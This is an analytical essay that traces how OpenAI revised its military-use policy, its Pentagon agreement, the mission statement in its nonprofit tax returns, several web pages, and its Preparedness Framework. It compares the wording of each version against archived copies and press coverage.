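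OpenAI did not mention national security in either changelog entry for 2025. The January entry refers to "prohibitions under applicable laws" and the October entry to "a universal set of policies". The Databricks copy also shows that a changelog date can be later than the date the text went online. It was printed on 3 October but already contained an entry for 29 October, the day the policy took effect, so the text was online at least 26 days before the changelog date.

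In a June 2026 statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) gave a flattering summary of this history, saying its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in areas like national security without appropriate human review. The October 2025 text does prohibit this, and the pre-2024 ban on high-risk government decisions went further. But a reader who knew only that summary would think the present rule was an old one that OpenAI had kept, and would not learn that OpenAI once banned all military uses.

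### The agreement with the Department of War

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use commercial AI models on its classified networks. Its talks with Anthropic failed, and Anthropic said it could not get contractual bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported a memo in which Altman told his staff that OpenAI would set the same limits. He announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

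The next day, OpenAI published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also quoted part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract wording is narrower than the red lines, because it stops the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

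OpenAI responds that it runs the models in its own cloud, controls the safety systems around them, and has staff with security clearances involved. It argues that autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. It also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The quoted passage only partly supports that last claim. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, in a sentence about testing, but no date for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

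After widespread criticism, OpenAI revised both the agreement and its published account, and marked the revision clearly. Under a heading at the top of the post, "Update on March 2, 2026", OpenAI explains why it added language and quotes the two new clauses. The original text follows, still beginning with "Yesterday we reached an agreement". An abridged copy of OpenAI's statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre dated 2 March, has the same opening. Altman said the company had been wrong to hurry the announcement, according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). Readers could find the change without an archive because OpenAI had done what critics wanted in January 2024.

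Close reading was still useful, because OpenAI's summary is stronger than the clauses it summarises. The company says its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", but the clause says they shall not be "intentionally" used for it. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that such wording was a "get out of jail free card", since intelligence agencies have long described the American data they gather while watching foreigners as incidental. The post also says that serving agencies such as the NSA, which intercepts communications, would require "a new agreement". In a message on X quoted by The Intercept, Altman said it would require a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds like an easier requirement to meet.

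The post may also have described terms that were not yet final. On 3 March SiliconANGLE cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised agreement. Outsiders couldn't check the post against the contract because neither side had published the full text. Mulligan wrote on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

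The Intercept's lawsuit brought some of the contract documents to light in September 2026. One, labelled P00003, expands the 2025 contract and calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down requests. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded contract, P00003, that day. OpenAI says the released document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. This would fit its February post, in which it said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

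A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and days later said that it was not final and that the correct one would follow. The Intercept, which disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked for only final documents, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. The evidence doesn't settle whether the phrase was ever in force, but even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon asked for the phrase. In the update that OpenAI signed on 27 February, the section has the same heading, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it.

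### What OpenAI now permits

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for this work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and said that its agreement with the Department of War was consistent with them. The principles go well beyond anything the company had said in 2024. OpenAI writes that it does not "categorically exclude" the use of its technology in "offensive and defensive military operations". Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they need closer scrutiny. OpenAI still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, war crimes, and the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It says such judgment does not require a human decision on every action the system takes, but humans must set the conditions, such as the type of target and the limits on time and area.

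OpenAI defends this position by arguing that elected governments should decide how democracies defend themselves, and that the same operation can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose. It also acknowledges that the principles "reflect an evolution in our approach", so readers don't have to infer the policy change from a missing phrase.

In the usage policies that apply from 20 November 2026, OpenAI links to these principles and extends the approval rule to law enforcement. It disclosed both changes in the changelog and on its help page. Comparing the policies with the Databricks copy reveals an addition that neither notice mentions. OpenAI may now grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". It gives national security as its first example, but doesn't limit the exceptions to that area or say which restrictions it can lift. The policies still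 ban developing and using weapons, but don't make clear whether approved partners must follow that ban.

The usage policies link to the principles, which are in a separate file, so OpenAI could change what the policies mean in practice by editing that file, without touching the policy page or its changelog. OpenAI says it will communicate changes to the principles "directly". In the same sentence, it mentions sharing lessons within the company but doesn't say whether it would also tell the public.

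### Which of the 2024 predictions held?

Suchman expected OpenAI to support military operations while staying clear of weapons in a narrow sense. The 2025 contract fitted that description at first, at least as the press reported it. By July 2026, OpenAI was willing to consider work on targeting, which went further than she had suggested and is hard to describe as staying clear of weapons.

Khlaaf's reading of the text was also right. The contract's phrase "all lawful purposes" is close to the standard of legality that she thought the 2024 rewrite favoured. OpenAI would reply that its safety systems and cleared staff add protections beyond what the law requires. That is true if they work as described, but outsiders can't test them. Her other prediction, that language models would make military operations less precise and kill more civilians, remains open because the deployments are classified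 and none of the published documents report results.

OpenAI now has a review process that national security customers must go through, which partly answers Myers West's question about enforcement. But the company still decides on exceptions to its own rules, and only parts of the Pentagon contract are public.

Felix's assurance has held up least well. In January 2024 he said that OpenAI disallowed any use of its technology to develop or use weapons or to injure others, "including by the military". Under the 2026 principles, OpenAI could approve a military system that helps people use force, provided that humans exercise appropriate judgment over it.

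This doesn't prove that the deletion caused what followed. Seventeen months passed between the rewrite and the $200 million Defense Department contract in June 2025, and by then the Pentagon was courting every leading AI company, regardless of what their policies had said in 2023. OpenAI could also have waited to change its rules until the day it wanted to sign. Removing the ban early spared it the greater awkwardness of announcing the ban's end and the contract together.

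## How did the mission wording change?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent changed the mission statement in its tax returns five times between tax years 2016 and 2024. Few people noticed until February 2026, when news outlets reported that the word "safely" was gone. As with the military ban, critics took the missing word as a sign of what the company now valued, but the full series of returns only partly supports that reading.

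### Nine returns, six wordings

The news organisation ProPublica publishes the tax returns of US nonprofits in a searchable database. Its *Openai Inc* page lists nine returns, one for each year from 2016 to 2024. The mission line appears in six different wordings across these returns.

| Returns for | Aim | Safety | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "advance digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Open sharing of plans; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
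| 2018, 2019 | Same | Same | "unconstrained" stays, open sharing goes |
| 2020 | Benefit "humanity" | Same | Same |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same |
| 2022, 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same, plus "safely" | Same |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | None |

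The sentence OpenAI dropped from its return for 2018 described its wish to build AI "as part of a larger community" and to "openly share our plans and capabilities". OpenAI had given some warning in its April 2018 Charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". But that warning was about research papers, and the dropped sentence had also covered the company's plans.

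The 2020 edit looks like copy-editing. OpenAI cut "as a whole" after "humanity" and replaced "We think" with "OpenAI believes", which doesn't agree with "want to help" later in the sentence. Cutting "as a whole" doesn't seem to have changed the meaning, since OpenAI kept the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI changed its stated role from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. Willison also finds the new text more confident, since it replaces the path "most likely to benefit" humanity with AI that "benefits humanity". The change was smaller than it appears from the mission line alone, because the second page of the return for 2020 had already described OpenAI's mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity".

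OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission statement in its tax return for 2022. Anyone who read only the first page would have missed the change, because OpenAI filled in the mission line there with "See Schedule O", a reference to the supplement at the back of the form.

For 2024, OpenAI replaced the statement with a single 13-word sentence. Coverage focused on the removal of "safely" and of the phrase about financial return. OpenAI also dropped the aim of distributing AI's benefits evenly. The phrase "all of humanity" only partly replaces that aim, because a technology can benefit everyone and still benefit some people far more than others.

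The nine returns contain six wordings, so the mission statement changed five times, the same number Willison describes. Fortune's headline gives six changes, but the article lists six versions of the text, so Gioino or her editors probably counted the versions. Gioino also writes that "safely" was in every return before the one for 2024, but it was in only two. Her broader point holds, because all the earlier returns mentioned "safe AI technology", and the return for 2024 was the first in which OpenAI described its mission without any reference to safety.

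### Dating an edit from a tax return

Willison made the series easy to check by copying the mission statement from each return into git, a system that programmers use to record the versions of a file. Git stores a date with each version and can show the differences between any two. The date is normally when the version was saved, but users can set it by hand. Willison had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, help him "fake" the dates so that the versions would appear in order. The resulting public page shows the edits as if someone at OpenAI had been revising a single file since 2016.

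The dates on that page therefore show which year each return covers, not when OpenAI made each edit. When Willison writes that OpenAI dropped the openness sentence "in 2018", he means in the return for 2018. OpenAI filed that return on 15 November 2019, according to the page *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* on Civic Intelligence, a site that analyses nonprofit filings. The later date changes which events the edit seems to accompany. In 2018 OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and had just published its Charter, but by November 2019 it had a for-profit subsidiary and outside investors. Likewise, an officer signed the 2020 return, which omits "as a whole", on 15 November 2021.

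Tax returns are still firmer evidence than captures of web pages. A crawler may miss a page for months, but OpenAI has filed a return for every year. An officer signs and dates each return, and the tax authority and several independent databases hold copies that OpenAI can't alter. OpenAI could file an amended return, and ProPublica warns that its list may not include amendments, but an amended return would be a second document with a box ticked to identify it, whereas an edit to a web page replaces the old text.

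Returns are filed late and only once a year. Altman signed the 2023 return, which has the long statement, on 13 November 2024, and the 2024 return, which has the short one, on 17 November 2025. The returns alone narrow the change only to a period of just over a year, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI chose the new sentence before or after it completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025.

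The supplement to OpenAI's return for 2024 reports that the nonprofit changed its name on 28 October 2025, so someone was still working on the document after that day. This suggests that OpenAI chose the mission wording late, perhaps in the same few weeks. If so, calling it the mission "as of 2024" would be misleading, because 2024 is the year whose finances the return covers.

### Does the new wording put profit above safety?

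Alnoor Ebrahim, in an article for The Conversation republished by Tufts University, argues that the changes show OpenAI "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". He notes that OpenAI removed "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the same revision, which he connects to pressure from investors. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would have become debt unless the company became a more conventional business whose investors could own shares with no cap on their profits. Ebrahim adds that OpenAI reportedly disbanded its "mission alignment" team and that it faces lawsuits in which plaintiffs blame its products for deaths and psychological harm.

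Ebrahim writes that the changes signal this priority "explicitly", which is too strong. OpenAI did not state any order of priorities in the return. He infers this priority from the timing and the surrounding events, which fit one of the two deletions better than the other.

His argument is well supported for the phrase about financial return. The phrase had been in all eight earlier tax returns, and OpenAI removed it in the first one it signed after a restructuring meant to attract investors. In the tax return for 2023, OpenAI could still explain that its subsidiaries capped what investors and employees could earn and that the nonprofit was entitled to the rest. After the restructuring, the nonprofit held shares like the other investors. Ebrahim reports that OpenAI values the nonprofit's endowment at about $130 billion, most of which must be its stake in the company. A foundation whose wealth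 depends on the company's value would have struggled to call itself unconstrained by financial return, so deleting the phrase made the tax return more accurate while confirming that the phrase no longer applied.

His case about "safely" is weaker, and the return contains evidence on both sides. A few lines below the new mission statement, OpenAI still writes of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", in a passage about the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. OpenAI may still have held to the old aim, or nobody may have updated the older text on the second page. Either way, OpenAI did not systematically remove references to safety from the return.

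The nonprofit's grants shifted toward safety while its mission statement dropped the word "safely". In the return for 2024, OpenAI lists $7.6 million in grants, about $6.3 million (82%) of it for safety research. Most of this was for "superalignment", research on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Among the US grants that OpenAI itemised for 2023, when the mission still included "safely", only one, for $333,333, had a label that mentioned safety. These sums are tiny beside what the business spends, and OpenAI made the 2024 grants before it signed the return with the new mission, so they are poor evidence of the company's priorities. But they do count against the idea that the nonprofit was losing interest in safety as it shortened its mission.

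"Safely" had been in the mission line for only two returns, so its removal did not end a founding commitment. The six returns from 2016 to 2021 did not use the word, but they included the aim of safe AI technology. The 2024 revision left no mention of safety, which is new and a stronger ground for criticism than the loss of the one word.

Ebrahim also blames the attorneys general of California and Delaware for letting OpenAI drop safety from its mission. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, predicted when he announced the restructuring that "safety will be prioritized", and Ebrahim found no indication of whether Bonta knew about the deletion. Bonta cannot have learned of it from the tax return, which Altman signed 20 days after the restructuring, but he may have seen the same short mission statement in the restructuring papers. The agreement has protections that don't depend on the wording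 of the mission. Ebrahim lists one of them, a safety committee on the nonprofit's board that may be able to halt a product's release.

### The short sentence was already in the Charter

For its 2024 return, OpenAI took its mission almost word for word from the Charter, leaving out only the Charter's definition of AGI. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the "new company charter". Eight days later Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress in written testimony that the company's goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity".

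For more than seven years, OpenAI published two versions of its mission. The Charter had a short one, and the tax returns had a longer one that OpenAI kept revising without making it match the Charter. The wording that appeared in November 2025 would have looked like a new purpose to someone who had read only the returns, but it was recognisable from the Charter. This is the best reason to doubt that the revision marked a sudden change in OpenAI's purpose.

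It doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because the tax return omits the safety language that follows the sentence in the Charter. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI says that it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and a later section lists commitments on long-term safety. OpenAI could have copied that next sentence into the tax return too, since earlier mission statements on the form ran to several lines.

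OpenAI has said little about the revision. Gioino quotes its restructuring announcement, in which the company says it "rephrased" its mission and that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI was not responding to a question about the tax return. It also wrote in the announcement that it "planned" to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The past tense suggests that OpenAI was describing an older rewording, perhaps the move to the Charter's language in 2018. If so, the passage explains where the sentence came from but not why OpenAI waited until 2025 to put it in a tax return.

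Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still discusses safety elsewhere. On its website, the company says the mission requires it to advance AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact" at the same time. That supports the view that the shorter statement implies safety, but OpenAI can change its website at any time, while a mission statement in a signed return has to last at least until the next return.

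### "Our principles" and the missing pledge

On 26 April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), an article on the German technology news site heise, compared them with the Charter and found less about AGI and long-term risk and more about power and economics. The headline is wrong about the mission, which Altman repeats in the Charter's words, but the list of principles under it did change.

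Word counts support heise's comparison. "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in Altman's post, which is about twice as long. "Safe" and "safety" together appear eight times in the Charter and three times in the post. Altman devotes much of the extra length to topics the Charter barely covers. He defends OpenAI's purchases of enormous computing power, suggests that governments may need new economic models, and promises users wide freedom, with limits that OpenAI will relax as it gathers evidence.

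The most important omission from Altman's text is the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that has compatible values and is close to AGI, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI made the pledge because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. The nearest passage in Altman's text says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further".

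Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing and help a rival win, whereas under the new principles it would cooperate with rivals for a time and remain a competitor. Altman's version also allows for OpenAI to hold back its own work until others agree that a problem is solved, which the Charter's pledge did not. But it sets no condition that would trigger collaboration, so an outsider could never show that the time for it had come.

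The old pledge was not easy to enforce either. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close to success, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". But critics could ask in any year whether another laboratory met those conditions, and OpenAI would have had to explain why not.

OpenAI has also left out the statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning its main obligation is to act in humanity's interest. It has kept the commitment against concentrated power but changed it. The Charter covers OpenAI's own influence over AGI and uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", while Altman promises to resist "the potential of this technology" to put power in the hands of a few. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that his alternative to a few dominant companies is wide access for users, which would allow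 OpenAI to remain one of the dominant companies.

The Charter was still online on 16 August 2026, sixteen weeks after Altman's post. A copy of the page from that day has the full text, including the pledge to stop competing. OpenAI introduces it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Altman introduces his own list as the principles that "guide our work" and does not mention the Charter. The company thus has two current sets of principles, and neither contains guidance on which applies when they differ. Checking whether OpenAI has edited the Charter's text over the years would require archived copies.

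"Our principles" has a date and an author, and OpenAI did not overwrite anything to publish it, so it is not a silent edit in the ordinary sense. Under the heading of adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder stresses the other half of that principle, in which OpenAI reserves the right to change course. The two halves are connected, because a company that expects to revise its principles has more reason to promise notice.

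The post only partly fulfills that promise. It shows when OpenAI adopted the new list, but its reasons are general, such as the company's greater influence and an unpredictable future. It doesn't describe how the five principles differ from the four in the Charter, so readers learned about the missing pledge only if they or a journalist compared the two documents. OpenAI could reply that the Charter still applies unchanged. That would be a good answer if OpenAI gave it publicly, because it would mean the pledge is still in force.

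### The governing documents

OpenAI also changed an earlier statement about transparency in its tax returns, and outsiders reported no notice of the change at the time. In January 2024 Wired reported that the company no longer gave the public its governing documents on request. According to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024), which summarises Wired's findings, OpenAI had consistently stated in its returns that the public could see these documents and its financial statements. When Wired asked for them, Niko Felix, the spokesperson who had answered The Intercept's questions about the military ban earlier that month, indicated that the policy had changed in 2022. He said OpenAI now followed standard industry practice by not distributing internal documents.

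The later returns confirm the change. In the supplement to Form 990, nonprofits have to describe whether the public could see their financial statements, governing documents and rules on conflicts of interest that year, and if so how. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law." Altman signed the 2023 return in November 2024, ten months after Wired's report, so by then OpenAI's official account matched what Felix had told the reporter.

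OpenAI's older returns did not quite promise that it would keep providing the documents, because the form requires a description of the past year, but they gave readers good reason to expect a copy. According to Felix, OpenAI stopped providing them in 2022, and the public learned of this from a journalist's request in 2024. US law still requires the nonprofit to let people inspect its application for tax exemption and its annual returns.

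The refusal matters for the mission statement because a nonprofit's governing documents set out its purpose and its directors' powers, so outsiders would check them to see whether OpenAI's legal commitments had changed along with the wording. In the return for 2024, OpenAI reports significant changes to those documents since its previous return, but its explanation mentions only the new name. If the restructuring also changed the clause that defines the nonprofit's purpose, the return doesn't disclose it, and OpenAI no longer offers the public the document that would show it.

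## Which company pages were taken down or reworded in 2025, and why?

OpenAI can change or remove its company pages, unlike the nonprofit's old tax returns, which stay on public record. In the first half of 2025, reporters noticed that it had removed or reworded three pages: one about diversity, a policy paper on AI and the US economy, and the announcement of a deal with the designer Jony Ive. Archived copies show that the old text disappeared between two dates in each case, but only the copies of the Ive announcement include a reason.

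### The diversity page

OpenAI used to have a page on its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In the page's text, *What we believe*, the company tied DEI to its mission, arguing that anyone building AI for all of humanity must respect the perspectives of "the full spectrum of humanity". It called its investment in diversity "ongoing" and promised to keep improving its work in "creating a diverse, equitable, and inclusive organization".

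In February 2025, TechCrunch reported that the address of OpenAI's diversity commitment page now led to a different page, "Building dynamic teams". Katsha (2025), in *OpenAI Removes Diversity Commitment Page From Its Website*, did not find the word "diversity" there. In the new text, OpenAI said it wanted an environment "where everyone can feel comfortable contributing within the framework of our shared values". AIN's *OpenAI follows in the footsteps of Meta, Google, and Amazon* (2025) quotes another line, in which OpenAI argued that ideas get stronger when people from different backgrounds test and debate them. OpenAI still spoke well of varied backgrounds, but now on the grounds that they produce better ideas. The old page had treated respect for different perspectives as a condition of building AI for everyone.

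Katsha's article doesn't mention that the old page also had a paragraph on reducing the harmful biases that AI systems learn. That paragraph was about OpenAI's products, whereas the rest of the page was about its staff.

According to Katsha, TechCrunch found that the old page was available on 22 January and unavailable by 27 January, so OpenAI replaced it within a week of Donald Trump taking office on 20 January. Trump's administration opposed DEI programmes.

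OpenAI's use of a redirect also makes the change harder to study. A redirect sends a visitor's browser from one address to another, and a crawler that meets one records a status code in the 300s instead of the usual 200. A researcher who lists only captures with a 200 code, a common way to skip error pages, would see them stop in January and might conclude that OpenAI had put nothing in the page's place. The Wayback Machine lists captures of the new text separately, under that text's own address. The redirect also doesn't show when OpenAI posted the new text, because "Building dynamic teams" could have been online for some time before OpenAI sent visitors there.

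No capture gives OpenAI's reason for the change, and Katsha's article includes no reply from the company. AIN nevertheless reported as fact that Trump's new policy was "forcing" OpenAI to remove the page. The timing and the behaviour of other companies support a connection. Katsha reports that in January Amazon removed sections headed "Equity for Black People" and "LGBTQ+ Rights" from its company policy. Alphabet, Google's parent, dropped a sentence about making diversity "part of everything we do" from its new annual report, after including it in its reports from 2021 to 2024. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team’s mission statement, removing equity focus* adds that The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs Watchtower, found that Google had replaced phrases such as "underrepresented groups" on its Responsible AI team's page.

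When several large companies delete similar language within weeks of each other, they are probably responding to the same pressure, but it is too strong to say that this pressure forced OpenAI to change its wording. OpenAI may have acted on legal advice, to stay on good terms with the new administration, or because its managers already wanted different wording and saw that the change would now attract less criticism.

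AIN also claimed in its headline that OpenAI was "pulling out of DEI program", but the page's removal doesn't establish that. The old page mentioned "a wide range of initiatives" without naming any or giving targets or figures, so outsiders had nothing to check before the change and can't tell from the page whether any of the work stopped afterwards. Hiring data or employees' accounts could show this. The "core values" of 2023 at least gave applicants a list they could use to judge the company.

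### The "politically unbiased" line

OpenAI changed its policy paper at about the same time, and in this case it gave a reason. The paper, its "economic blueprint", is a set of proposals to the US government on subjects such as energy, export rules and national security testing. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), a summary by China's state news agency, the original draft said that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default". OpenAI deleted those words from the version it published on Monday 13 January 2025, and TechCrunch reported the deletion the next day.

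In the revised version, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the section on users' preferences says that people should be able to personalise their AI tools, that government and industry should fund lessons in how to do it, and that users should be responsible for the effects of what they do with AI. It doesn't mention political bias. The copy of the blueprint in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, doesn't contain the line about political bias either, although it carries the date 13 January. A researcher who relied on that database would see no sign that an earlier version existed.

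TechCrunch and The Information's *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy* (2025) separately quote the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from the original proposal. The Information's reporter had interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on the Friday before the release, and he had pointed her to the proposal. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the edit when TechCrunch asked.

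It is less clear whether OpenAI ever posted the old version publicly. Xinhua describes the blueprint as "recently published", which suggests that OpenAI replaced a public file within hours. But The Information's reporter may have worked from an advance copy. If the sentence appeared only in press drafts, OpenAI cut it before publication, as publishers often do, and the change wasn't a silent edit. A capture of the file from early on 13 January containing the old sentence would show that it had been public.

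A policy tracker would probably have missed the deletion, because the sentence was in the blueprint, a PDF linked from a short web page. That page only summarizes the blueprint and doesn't mention political bias, so comparing two versions of its text would not have revealed the deletion.

On the same web page, OpenAI (2025) calls the blueprint "a living document", which means readers can expect changes but doesn't show them when one has been made. In a note there dated 20 February 2025, OpenAI says that it added proposals on training workers. The February version has a new subtitle, "Advancing AI Education", and its section on preferences is unchanged from January and still lacks the deleted line. OpenAI never added a note about that deletion to the page.

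The spokesperson told TechCrunch that the edit was part of an effort to "streamline" the document, and that other OpenAI documents, including the Model Spec, "make the point on objectivity". The streamlining explanation is hard to believe, because the edit cut only about ten words and the revised blueprint still includes an account of the 1865 British law that required a person with a flag to walk in front of every car.

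The second half is accurate. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The Model Spec also has more influence on the product than the blueprint does. OpenAI has since written that it wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec, whereas it wrote the blueprint to persuade politicians. Removing the sentence from the blueprint therefore made little difference to anyone worried about slanted answers from ChatGPT.

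"Objective" and "politically unbiased" differ slightly, however, because a model can report facts accurately and still choose ones that favour one party. The deleted phrase, "politically unbiased", was therefore the more specific standard. But OpenAI returned to that standard within the year. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published in July, expressly applied "objective by default" to topics with competing political viewpoints. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, opens with "ChatGPT shouldn’t have political bias in any direction." This is stronger than the deleted line, which said only that models should "aim" to be unbiased.

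OpenAI restated the principle firmly nine months later, so it probably hadn't given it up in January. The deletion looks more like a decision about what to show Washington that week. Trump was about to take office, and his allies were accusing AI chatbots of censoring conservative views. Xinhua's summary names Elon Musk and David Sacks, the incoming administration's adviser on AI, who had called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke". That pressure could have been a reason to keep a promise of neutrality, but also a reason to drop it, because the promise gives a company's opponents a standard by which to accuse it. Lehane told The Information that although OpenAI tried to make its systems neutral, "there’s a subjective nature to that". His remark is the closest thing on record to a reason for avoiding the phrase, though he didn't offer it as one and spoke before the edit became news.

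### The io announcement

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, the hardware startup of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. It published a post and a nine-minute video in which Altman and Ive discussed their plans. OpenAI took both down about a month later.

The cause was a trademark infringement lawsuit by Iyo, a hearing-device company that began in Google's research lab for long-shot projects. Iyo sued because its name sounds the same as "io". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit*, reports that a judge granted a temporary restraining order barring OpenAI from using the "io" name while the court considered the dispute.

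OpenAI replaced the announcement with a notice that read, "This page is temporarily down due to a court order following a trademark complaint". OpenAI named iyO as the complainant and said it disagreed with the complaint and was reviewing its options. It posted the same notice on X on 22 June, according to Stuff, a South African technology magazine.

Some coverage still implied that the takedown was secret. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI and Jony Ive remove 'io' branding mentions over trademark lawsuit* (2025) said OpenAI had "quietly pulled down" the post, though it also printed the company's explanation. Laptop Mag's *Altman and Ive's internet-breaking 'io' project just vanished* said OpenAI had "quietly" scrubbed every mention of the startup, then quoted the notice. The takedown wasn't a silent edit by the definition used here, because OpenAI stated both the change and the reason where a reader would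 look for the missing text.

Without the notice, archived copies would show an announcement in May and an empty page in June, and readers might have concluded that the deal had collapsed. 9to5Mac reported that the deal was going ahead. A single capture from late June gives the approximate date of the change and OpenAI's reason for it. A company could post any explanation it liked, so confirmation has to come from the court, and the judge's order matches the notice.

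OpenAI couldn't remove every trace at once. Neowin, a technology news site, found that the company had set the video to private on YouTube, but Laptop Mag found the old title, "Watch the film | Sam and Jony introduce io", among Google's top results and the reveal still on X. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI’s Partnership With Legendary iPhone Designer Jony Ive* incorrectly told readers they would no longer find any mention of the deal on OpenAI's website or social media, since the notice OpenAI had posted in both places named the startup. Search results and social media posts like these can help date a removal when a crawler missed the page, though they usually disappear sooner than captures do.

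OpenAI later published a new announcement of the merger, and the old text became evidence in court when Iyo asked for sanctions, arguing that OpenAI had violated the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in 'io' Trademark Suit* (2025) describes the hearing on 9 September, where Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Iyo's lawyers that the new post used language similar to the version OpenAI had taken down. But she repeatedly pressed Iyo for clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and questioned whether the post marketed any actual products.

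## Have safety commitments been cut without notice?

OpenAI announced the largest revision of its safety commitments and published the full text with a list of changes, but the list omitted several cuts. On 15 April 2025, the revised Preparedness Framework replaced the version adopted on 18 December 2023. Both versions are still on OpenAI's server, so the dates and wording are not in doubt.

### The two versions compared

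In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act on its own. It would grade each model with and without safeguards, and the grade with safeguards would decide whether it could release the model. In 2025 OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels. It now applies them to what a model can do without safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

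OpenAI described the revision in a public post and in a 12-item changelog at the back of the new document.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Did OpenAI list the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The new rule, but not the old ceiling |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tested for each kind of misuse | Mentioned only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI releases | No |
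| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Removed | Yes |
| A rival's risky release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards | Clearly in the post, vaguely in the changelog |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | If OpenAI's forecasts justify them | No |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | If OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | No |
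| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Given lower priority | In the changelog only |

The release rule changed less than Goldman and Kahn's summary suggests. They described the old rule as a promise not to release any model above medium risk, and the new one as a willingness to release high-risk models with precautions. But in 2023 OpenAI already allowed itself to release a model that was "high" without safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to "medium", and it gave a worked example of this process for a highly persuasive model.

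The bigger change was in how OpenAI would judge the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun the same tests with the safeguards in place and use the new grade. In the 2025 changelog it called this approach "flawed", and there is a good argument for that. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but a user who gets round the refusals can still use those skills. OpenAI now wants evidence that each safeguard works, which is a better approach, but it has dropped the fixed pass mark. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the leaders make the final decision. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI has to be.

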